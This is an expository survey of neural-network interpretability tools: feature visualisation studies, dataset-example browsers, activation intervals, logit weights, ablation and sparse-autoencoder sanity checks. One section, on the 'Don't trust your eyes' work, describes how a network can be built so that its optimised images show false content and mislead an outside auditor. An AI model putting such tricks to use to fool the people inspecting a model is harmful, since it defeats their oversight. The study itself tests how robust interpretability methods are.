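Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much the pictures help people predict what activates a channel. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten people took part in the main experiment.

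Participants were right 82% of the time (±4 points, two standard errors) with optimised images as references and 92% (±2) with natural photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

A second experiment with 23 people gave an even wider gap, 72% against 91%. Experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, photographs still did better than synthesised images, at 73% against about 65%. Channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked as especially interpretable did only slightly better than random ones, which makes it less likely that the published pictures were unusually good.

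The test can be criticised for favouring photographs as explanations, since its questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. The test also has a limit that matters for browsers, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range. This made the task as easy as possible, so the results don't measure how well either display prepares a reader for weak and middling responses, which are much more common.

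The test also didn't address the central claim, that optimised images reveal what *causes* a unit to respond. After reviewers and audiences raised this, the same group ran a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a neutral-coloured square covering a different part. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which someone who knows what causes the response should be able to do.

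The group recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference image or none. Accuracy was 68% with optimised images and 60% with no references. It was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The differences among the four kinds of reference image were not statistically significant. Always choosing the copy whose main object was uncovered would have scored about 63%.

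The 2021 result is weaker evidence against optimised images than the 2020 one, because the task was so hard that one display had little room to beat another. No display helped much, and even the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points above the public when they took the test. The study also used covering squares of only one size and units from only 18 places in the network. Still, if optimised images isolated causes as clearly as their supporters believed, they should have shown an advantage in this test.

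### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues went further in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023, published at ICML 2024) and asked whether the pictures can be wrong altogether. Geirhos, Zimmermann and their co-author Wieland Brendel had also worked on both studies with participants, so the main criticisms of the method come from overlapping teams.

They began by building a network whose optimised images are false. Take unit F, which responds to feathers, and unit D, which responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier, E, whose output is 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image that is being optimised. The classifier's job is easy, because optimization starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph. With a large constant k, three more units complete the circuit:

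B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals the feather unit. During optimisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals the donut unit. An optimised image for A will therefore show a donut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give the whole last layer of InceptionV1 false images, including the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

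Another trick needs no classifier. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so a builder can add units that stay at zero for all ordinary inputs and switch on only at those extreme levels. Geirhos and colleagues used such units to make all 512 optimised images in one layer of ResNet-50 look nearly the same, with no change in accuracy. Both tricks require control of the network, so they matter mostly to an outside auditor, such as a regulator inspecting a company's model, and less to a researcher studying InceptionV1, who has no reason to expect sabotage.

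Geirhos and colleagues also ran a sanity check on an ordinary network, InceptionV1. If an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Optimised images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

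How much this counts against the pictures depends on what they should share with photographs. A defender could say that an optimised image is supposed to leave out most of what a photograph contains. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in fine detail, but point out that the scores are also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat should resemble a cat. The check used only the last-layer units for whole classes, because it is clear what those should respond to, so it didn't test the pictures of middle-layer channels that made up most of Microscope.

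Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical argument applies to any display that shows only a unit's extremes. Suppose a function of one number between 0 and 1 has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1. It might stay near 0 until just before x = 1, or it might jump to nearly 1 right after x = 0 and stay there. At x = 0.5 the first function is near 0 and the second is near 1, so someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5. They proved that the same problem holds for neural networks in general, even if one only wants to know whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

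The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the pictures are useless in practice. The 2020 experiment tested almost exactly this question on real photographs, though only at the extremes, and people with optimised images answered correctly 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also wrote in 2017 that the method would never be enough by itself.

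Later work has tried to make the synthesised images more natural. *VITAL* (ICCV 2025) describes a method that still starts from a random image, but adjusts it until its activations across several layers have a distribution like that of real ImageNet pictures used as references. This could answer the complaint that networks process optimised images differently from photographs. However, it also brings the method closer to simply showing photographs, and again makes it hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the references.

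### Why the method didn't pass to language models

A program can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 and check whether the unit responds more. It can't change a token in a language model's input by a small amount, so it can't follow a gradient smoothly from "dog" to "cat". It also can't try every possible input. The older language model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives more than 10^53 possible passages of 12 tokens.

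Early attempts to synthesise text inputs started with a blend of tokens and gradually narrowed it to one. Poerner, Roth and Schütze had moderate success with this on a small model in 2018, but Bäuerle and Wexler's attempt on BERT failed.

Goh and colleagues got around the problem for image neurons in CLIP, a model with an image side and a text side that scores how well a picture and a caption match. They fixed one image neuron and searched for the text that would give the highest score with it, using hill climbing, which keeps a change whenever it improves the result. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, one result contained "omg!", and for a happiness neuron one began "love a smile like this". The results are fragments mixed with hashtags and broken words, and the published ones were hand-picked from sets of 28. The search depends on CLIP's two-sided design, so it doesn't work for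 a neuron inside an ordinary language model.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for the blend of tokens that most activated each of 924 BERT neurons, without requiring the blend to match a real word. These blends produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the single word that activated each neuron most. But the blends didn't resemble any word. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67 and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15.

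Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons in BERT don't stand for words, but noted that the blends might instead be the equivalent of the noise that unconstrained optimisation produces in images. The method can find words in some cases when applied to groups of neurons. When they optimised for the 250 neurons that responded most to a given word, relative to each neuron's own maximum, the closest word to the result was the given word 67% of the time.

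The most successful attempt came in January 2024, from Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. They searched among real tokens and added a fluency constraint, which plays the part that the frequency penalty plays for images:

L(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation on prompt t, and CE(t) is a language model's average loss on the prompt, which is low for natural text. The program keeps eight prompts, each with a different λ, to try several trade-offs between fluency and activation. It uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens. For each prompt, it makes 32 copies, each with one token replaced, runs the model on every copy to measure the actual effect, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. It repeats this 300 times.

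Thompson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B, an open model. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Using the search, they also found that it responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to odd combinations such as "example f.ie.", which would be very hard to find in ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, the synthesised prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 units more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of real text.

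The method has limits that explain why a browser would leave it out. When Thompson and colleagues tried it on random directions in the residual stream and restricted the search to reasonably fluent prompts, real passages produced slightly higher activations. The results also depend heavily on the starting point. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. As with images, the results show only the extremes, and below an activation of 5 the neuron responds to many things unrelated to examples.

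Computing time is another obstacle. One run took about 200 seconds on a single GPU, so one run per feature for a dictionary of a million features would take that GPU more than six years. Searching a large body of text for real passages takes much less computing time per unit, because one pass through the text covers thousands of units. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend their method for studying a few units closely. They didn't try it on dictionary features, though they thought that would be valuable.

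### Optimised images for dictionary features

Synthesised images remained in use for image networks after the shift from neurons to dictionary features. In June 2024, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Besides the new curve detectors, the paper shows an optimised image for one feature in each layer, next to photographs from ten evenly spaced activation intervals between zero and the feature's maximum. It shows the same for the most similar neuron, so readers can compare the two.

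The photographs show how a feature behaves on normal inputs, and Gorton used the optimised images to help isolate what activates it. In one comparison, a neuron responds to boundaries with fur on one side, while the corresponding feature responds to boundaries in general. The autoencoder apparently split the neuron into this feature and another for fur. To check the curve detectors, Gorton also drew artificial curves at many angles and measured the response to each, which is more direct evidence than the photographs or optimised images.

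Some dictionary features still respond to more than one thing. One neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions split into two single-curve features and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature grew weaker and the single-curve features stronger.

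Gorton made the pictures with Lucent, a version of the 2017 image-making software for the programming library PyTorch, and found that its copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one kind of layer. The difference changed the network's behavior significantly, so Gorton corrected it. A browser that makes its pictures from a slightly different copy would show units that no longer match the published research.

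Gorton's study presents selected features in a paper and does not give each feature its own page. The third-party browser for InceptionV1 has a page for each neuron and describes its optimised images as hypotheses about what the neurons respond to.

### A change of meaning

In 2017, "feature visualization" meant making images by optimization, although Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted that some researchers also used the term for methods that highlight the important parts of an existing input. For language models, Thompson and colleagues used the term "dreaming" instead, because there is nothing visual to show.

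By 2026, "feature visualisation" had come to refer to the displays that replaced optimised images. Luger and colleagues call "feature vis" an essential tool for studying features and neurons, by which they mean seeing how a unit activates across the full range of the data. A reader who traces the term from an Anthropic paper of 2026 back to Distill will find it used there for a different method.

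## Showing what a unit responds to with examples from data

The simplest way to show what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of real inputs and display the ones that activate the unit most. A program can do this for every unit at once by keeping a short list of inputs for each unit and replacing the weakest entry whenever a new input activates the unit more.

Microscope showed what a unit responds to with pieces of training images, and Neel Nanda's Neuroscope did the same with text for 25 language models. According to *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), a Neuroscope page shows the 20 passages that activate a neuron most, each 1,024 tokens long, with the tokens colored by activation. Nanda searched text similar to each model's training data. For models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, he searched 2 billion tokens of it.

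DeepDecipher, another neuron browser, combines Neuroscope's examples with two other kinds of data. Garde and colleagues warn that all three kinds of data depend on a neuron's strongest activations, which may not be typical of that neuron.

### How the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on contracts and 6 on recipes. If the data contains 20 contracts that activate it above 6, they fill all 20 places on the page. The neuron then looks as though it detects contracts, even if nine in ten of its activations come from recipes.

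Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their highest activations, but respond to unrelated concepts at lower ones. They considered the focus on top examples a weakness of their earlier work.

Examples from a single dataset can also give a clear but misleading picture of a unit, because the unit may respond to something different in other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, which summarizes each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while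 those from novels described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. They showed two annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
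|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. A bigger problem for feature browsers is that annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the unit for anything.

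Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main explanations, besides mistakes by the annotators. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region of the activation space in each collection. The other is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning.

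Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, but that this pattern often did not carry over from one collection of text to another. It held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any single collection, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and the smaller set of Wikipedia passages.

The study is small, and its main experiments cover only one layer of one model, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the same thing happens there. It recommends testing any interpretation on several datasets. Using the model's own training data, as Neuroscope tried to do, helps with the problem that each dataset is narrow. But the top examples for the neuron that responds to both contracts and recipes would still all be contracts.

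### Studying the whole range of a neuron

One remedy is to look at weaker activations too. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already noted that real images have an advantage over optimised ones here, because they show what activates a neuron to different extents. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Olah and others did this thoroughly for the curve neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, as part of the Distill circuits series.

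"Curve Detectors" separates several claims that people tend to treat as one when they say a neuron detects curves. Causality means that the neuron responds to the curves themselves and not to something that tends to appear with them. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curves, whatever their color, brightness or size. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. Looking at a few of the examples that activate the neuron most strongly isn't enough to settle any of these claims.

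Much of the work concerned one neuron, 3b:379. The researchers looked at its value before the ReLU step, because this also shows how close the neuron came to activating. The value averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. Positive values became exponentially rarer as they increased.

They then picked images at random from every part of the neuron's activation range. The strongest activations came from curves much like the one in its optimised image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle. If the neuron had a common second function, unrelated images should have appeared in the sample.

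Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". The images came in equal numbers from each 100-unit band of activation. The labels matched the activations well, but the neuron also responded to many images labeled "unrelated". When the researchers highlighted the parts that contributed to the activation, they found subtle curves in many of these images. Cammarata had found them hard to judge because looking at so many curves caused afterimages. Many of the top images were of clocks, so without the highlighting a reader could have concluded that the neuron detects clocks.

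### Weighting examples by activation

Strong activations of 3b:379 are so rare that they were invisible on a plot of how often each level occurs. This raises the question of how much a neuron's weak activations matter, since nearly all of its activations are weak. The researchers answered it with a plot of each level's contribution to the expected value, or average activation:

contribution of level a = a · p(a)

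Here p(a) is how often level a occurs. An activation of 10 counts ten times as much as an activation of 1, which makes sense because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, so larger values have larger effects.

Suppose the activations above zero follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The share of activations above a threshold t is

e^(−t/μ)

but their share of the expected value is

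(1 + t/μ) · e^(−t/μ)

When the threshold t is three times the mean, the 5% of activations above it account for 20% of the total. For 3b:379, the images that Cammarata labeled as curves or imperfect curves made up 55% of the expected value. The researchers considered this a conservative measure, partly because some later steps in the network pass on only the highest value in an area.

The researchers had expected to study the family of ten curve neurons in a week, but the work took months. No one could study every unit in a browser this way, so browsers need an automated version of the analysis.

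### Eleven activation intervals

The 2023 browser automated the sampling part of the method. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens of the transformer's training data. They took only ten tokens from each passage, presumably so that one long document couldn't fill a page. For each feature, they divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. The page shows random examples from each interval. The intervals are numbered from the top down, starting at 0, so the examples in interval 5 have about half the activation of those in interval 0.

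Equal widths matter because a plain random sample would contain almost only weak activations. Suppose a feature's activations follow the exponential pattern and its maximum is 11 times the mean. The lowest interval then contains 63% of the activations, and the highest contains about one in 35,000. Taking examples from every interval lets a reader see both weak and strong activations. But the page gives the two intervals similar space, although the lowest has 22,000 times as many activations as the highest.

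An outside researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders objected to this in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the researcher estimated that the name of a Claude 3 Sonnet feature, which Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge, fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and compared it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The researcher asked for the pages to show each interval's share of the activations, as in "0.4% of activations".

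The objection matters most when a feature is used as an alarm. If a feature named "code error" is usually active on text without errors, and a system shuts down whenever it is active, most of the shutdowns will be false alarms. Raising the threshold will make the system miss some real errors. A commenter on the post agreed that features shouldn't get their names from their maximum activations alone, but argued that the percentage should weight each activation by its size, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. This is the reasoning behind the expected value plot. Bricken and colleagues also used that plot, and found that Arabic text accounts for most of the total activation of their Arabic-script feature. The weighting is well founded in their one-layer transformer, but they acknowledge that the case for larger models depends on conjecture.

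A browser can also choose examples by rank. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that the neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for small language models, shows examples from ranges such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50% of activations. Each label then includes the range's share of activations, which answers the objection. However, ranking this way gives less detail about the highest activations. In the exponential example, the top 0.1% would combine roughly the four highest of the 11 intervals.

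### Histograms and density

An activation histogram shows how many of a unit's activations fall at each level, which the intervals leave out. The density accompanies the histogram and is the share of all tokens on which the unit is active. Most features in run A/1 have densities between one in a thousand and one in a million.

Neuronpedia shows a feature's density above its examples. For feature 14100 in a dictionary for layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, it lists a density of 0.002%. The site ran 392,802 passages of 256 tokens for this dictionary, or about 100 million tokens, so the feature should be active on about 2,000 tokens.

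The density also helps readers decide whether a page is worth reading. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the densities of all the features in a dictionary, they often saw two clusters. In run A/16, one was centered near one token in 100,000 and the other near one in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the features in the higher-density cluster but almost none in the other. They think the lower-density cluster is an artifact of training the autoencoder rather than something in the transformer. A feature in that cluster would be active on about ten of the 100 million tokens, too few to provide an example for each of the 11 intervals.

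### The blinded scoring of 2023

Showing the full range of activations also allowed a fairer comparison between features and neurons. Adam Jermyn, a researcher on *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, Jermyn first wrote an interpretation based on all the intervals and on the tokens whose scores the unit raises, then awarded points using a rubric with five criteria.

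| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens whose scores the unit raises fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects on tokens that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because a unit with full marks for the tokens it raises has no tokens that don't fit, so it can't earn the point for separating them. Bricken and colleagues considered units scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

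The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Intervals of stronger activation matched the interpretations better than weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may sit at a slight angle to the one the network uses, which would mostly show up as odd examples at low activations. They say the features in their browser may therefore still be somewhat polysemantic.

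The gap between 0 and 12 is too large to explain by small differences in judgment, but the test had only one annotator, who helped write the paper and the rubric. Blinding probably helped less than in a drug trial, since someone who has read many of these pages can often guess which ones belong to neurons. The sample was small because scoring was slow, and it excluded dead and ultralow-density features. Bricken and colleagues don't believe the caveats they list affect the results.

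Scoring the output tokens made it harder for a feature to score well on tidy examples alone, since a feature with no points for output tokens can't score more than 11. Bricken and colleagues also scored features from the control transformer with shuffled weights. The pages for these features often show a single repeated word. Some of the features scored 0, and the others scored below the features of A/1, partly because shuffled weights have no sensible effect on the output.

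A high score still doesn't settle whether a unit is monosemantic, because researchers use the word in several ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at ICML 2026, lists five tests in current use: whether the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs, whether it reliably detects a concept, whether a short description fits it, whether it plays one causal role, and whether it resists being split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one test and fail another. Dataset examples are good evidence of whether the inputs are coherent, but they can't show that a unit plays a single causal role.

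### Choosing the text

The text used to train the model, the text used to train the dictionary, and the text that supplies the examples all affect a feature page. In the 2023 browser, all three came from the Pile, which Bricken and colleagues chose over Anthropic's internal data to make their experiments easier to reproduce.

The data used to train a dictionary determines which features exist. A comment on the Golden Gate Bridge post describes a dictionary trained only on chess data, in which every feature concerned chess. What readers can learn about a feature also depends on the data its examples are drawn from.

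Companies usually don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so browsers for these models often need substitute text. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a notice on OpenAI's GPT-4 feature visualizer stating that only 65,536 features are available and that the activations come from "The Pile (uncopyrighted)" instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Neuronpedia's Gemma page uses the same collection, which leaves out the Pile's books and subtitles. A feature that mainly responds to film dialogue might therefore seem to activate very rarely, or to represent something else. The three readings of neuron 221 in BERT show how misleading such a change of text can be.

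Willison's favorite find on OpenAI's site was feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. The feature may be polysemantic, or it may represent something more general, such as reporting to an authority. The examples alone aren't enough to tell which, but examples from the model's own training data might have helped.

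Gerstner and Schütze avoided the problem by picking a model with public training data. Their browser covers OLMo-7B, and its examples come from a random sample of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The sample has about 20 million tokens in 45,734 texts, much less than Neuroscope used, so it may not contain very rare patterns.

OpenAI trained a model of Python code with mostly zero weights, and ordinary collections of Python code did not give sensible top examples for it. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), these collections contain comments, variable names and strings with words that the model had never seen in training. The Neuronpedia team removed or replaced the unfamiliar words in an existing collection, which made the examples easier to interpret.

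### How much of the passage to show

Each example in the 2023 browser had nine tokens, the chosen token and four on either side, while each example in Neuroscope had 1,024. Short examples are quick to compare, and they are enough for a unit that responds to a particular word or phrase. But they can leave out the cause of an activation that depends on much earlier text, such as the topic announced in the first line of an article. Neuronpedia lets readers switch between a snippet and the full passage.

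GLUScope keeps the text before the chosen token and only two tokens after it. This loses little information, because in a model like OLMo an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The two extra tokens show what the model was supposed to predict next. Each text appears only once in a list, even if it contains many strong activations.

### Units with negative activations

Pages for dictionary features can start at zero because ReLU never produces a negative activation. Neurons in many current models have a different design, called a gated activation function. Llama and OLMo use a version known as SwiGLU:

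activation = Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

The two inputs, x_gate and x_in, measure how well the residual stream matches two different patterns. Each can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. If x_gate is 2 and x_in is −3, the activation is −5.3. If they are −1 and −3, it is 0.8, because Swish turns −1 into a small negative number and the product of two negative numbers is positive.

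GLUScope shows separate examples for each combination of signs of a neuron's two inputs, x_gate and x_in. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output direction closely matches the word "again". When both inputs are positive, they could see no obvious pattern. The strongest example is on the word "door", and the next is on the end of "volcanoes". When x_gate is positive and x_in is negative, which happens in 67.7% of cases, the next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest examples clearly involve "again" only when both inputs are negative, which happens 17% of the time. One of these is on the word "once", where "again" could follow.

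A page with only the highest activations would not have shown this. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so two negative inputs usually produce a much smaller activation than two positive ones, and the examples with two positive inputs fill the list. Gerstner and Schütze present this neuron in detail but don't report how many others behave like it. Their site has pages for only a few selected neurons, but they released data for every neuron in the model, and users can build more pages from it.

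Neurons in OpenAI's weight-sparse Python model also use both positive and negative activations. Neuronpedia's pages for them show the top activations of each sign side by side. One neuron activates positively on the keyword "for" and negatively on Python's "sorted" function, so a page showing only positive activations would miss its response to "sorted".

### From tuning curves to a text box

Examples from data only cover what the data contains. Clear curves are rare in photographs, and the photographs aren't labeled with each curve's angle or radius. To test generality, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves and varied the angle and curvature separately, as in Microscope's synthetic tuning curves.

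Each neuron's response peaked at its preferred angle and fell off on both sides. As one neuron's response faded, another's rose. Simple drawings could activate a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons responded regardless of color or whether the shape was filled in. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that photographs would have hidden.

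Words can't be varied in such small steps, so browsers for language models have no direct counterpart to a tuning curve. The closest equivalent is Neuronpedia's box where readers can enter their own text, which is most useful for trying to disprove an interpretation. If all of a unit's examples contain "once again", a reader can try "once more", "yet again", and "again" at the start of a sentence to see whether the unit responds to the word, the phrase or the idea of repetition.

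Neuron to Graph, whose results DeepDecipher displays, automates such tests. It starts with the passages that activate a neuron most and replaces their tokens to find which ones the activation depends on. It presents the results as a graph of tokens and their contexts. Garde and colleagues used these graphs to examine the eight neurons in a small model that respond to "apple", and judged that five responded to the company and two to the fruit, with one unclear. Because Neuron to Graph starts from the strongest examples, it can miss a meaning that appears only at weaker activations. A reader can test for such a meaning by typing text into a text box, but has to think of the meaning first.

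## Showing what a unit does to the model's output

Dataset examples and text boxes help a reader work out when a unit is active, but not how its activation affects the output. A reader of Microscope could learn that a neuron responds to car wheels without learning whether the network's answer depends on that neuron. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues included logit weights and ablation results on every feature page to show these effects, and their article adds a third test, pinned sampling.

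### Logit weights

A logit weight estimates how far a unit raises or lowers the score of one possible next token, per unit of activation. For a dictionary feature with direction d_i, Bricken and colleagues calculated the weights for the whole vocabulary at once:

logit weights = d_i · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

The direction d_i is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The layer's output weights, W_down, turn it into the 128 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix, W_unembed, turns the residual stream into a score for every token. In between, the transformer applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the 128 numbers and divides them by a measure of their spread. The spread depends on everything else in the residual stream, so no fixed matrix can reproduce the division exactly. Bricken and colleagues used a linear approximation, where π removes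 the mean and L multiplies each number by a fixed amount.

Only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities, so each feature's logit weights were shifted to make their median zero. Suppose the token "theorem" has a weight of 0.4. An activation of 1 multiplies the probability of "theorem" relative to a token at the median by about 1.5 (e^0.4), and an activation of 8 multiplies it by about 25 (e^3.2). Weak activations therefore affect the output much less than strong ones.

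The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest weights, next to a histogram of all of them. The histogram shows whether the top tokens stand out from the rest, which the list alone does not. For the DNA feature A/1/2937, the top tokens are strings such as AGT and GCC, which form a separate hump to the right of the main one. The base64 feature A/1/2357 has a more gradual transition, because a token such as "fr" appears in base64 strings but is also an abbreviation for French.

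Logit weights inside the main hump are probably noise. Features A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, from the two transformers, both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the period that follows "pone" has a high weight in both. Bricken and colleagues attribute the other weights to interference from superposition, and suggest that a feature's effect on tokens that were already implausible may not matter. A reader should therefore rely only on the tokens that stand apart from the hump.

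### Ablation and pinned sampling

Logit weights can overstate a feature's effect. The weights may be too small to matter even after multiplication by the activation. The feature may be active only where other features have already made its tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of layer normalization may be poor. Ablation checks for all three problems by measuring the feature's effect on the model's output for real text.

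Ablation and pinned sampling both replace a feature's activation with a chosen value, α, and leave the rest of the layer's activations alone:

x′ = x + (α − f_i(x)) d_i

For ablation, α is zero, so the formula subtracts the feature's contribution. Bricken and colleagues ran each passage up to the MLP layer, ablated the feature at every token, ran the rest of the transformer and recorded the change in each token's log probability. The page underlines tokens in one color where the feature had raised their probability and in another where it had lowered it. Because the formula changes only one feature's contribution, the autoencoder's reconstruction error stays in place and doesn't distort the result.

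The underlines are easy to misread. If a feature is active on the second token of a three-token passage, the page colors the background of the second token but underlines the third, because the activation affects the prediction of the next token. It can't affect predictions of tokens after that, because this transformer has no attention layer after its MLP layer. The article also describes the underline colors as blue and red in one place and as purple and orange in another.

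Pinned sampling holds a feature's activation at a high value while the transformer generates text. Bricken and colleagues prompted the transformer with the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, then held a feature at the highest activation they had observed and compared the results. They report that the generated text matched their interpretations of the features. A sample is easier to understand than a list of weights, but it only shows a feature's effect at one extreme of its range.

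### Why agreement counts as evidence

The autoencoder's training did not take the transformer's predictions into account, so it did not reward a feature that is active on base64 strings for also raising the scores of base64 tokens. When a feature did both, Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that the network uses the feature.

*Towards Monosemanticity* tested whether the text that activates a feature predicts which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude wrote a label for each feature or neuron based only on the text that activates it, then judged from the label whether a given token was one it makes more likely or a random one. Claude was right 74% of the time for dictionary features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%.

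The control with shuffled weights tests whether the features reflect what the network learned. Text has patterns of its own, and an autoencoder might find them even in the activations of a network that had learned nothing. Shuffling the entries of each weight matrix keeps the individual values but destroys the arrangement that training produced. The control's features were mostly either tied to a single token or hard to interpret, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

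This conclusion is harder to draw from labels alone in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the control on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested automated labels by asking a language model whether the marked tokens in a passage fitted the label. Labels for randomized versions of the small models scored relatively low, but for the largest model they scored about as well as labels for the trained version. Even so, features from randomized models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. The label scores depend only on activations, so this result makes a page's output panels more important.

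Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* because they also tested effects. They left the language model intact and kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the directions, another let them move only a limited distance, and a third fixed the encoder's weights. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing features makes precise, targeted changes to the model's behavior, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

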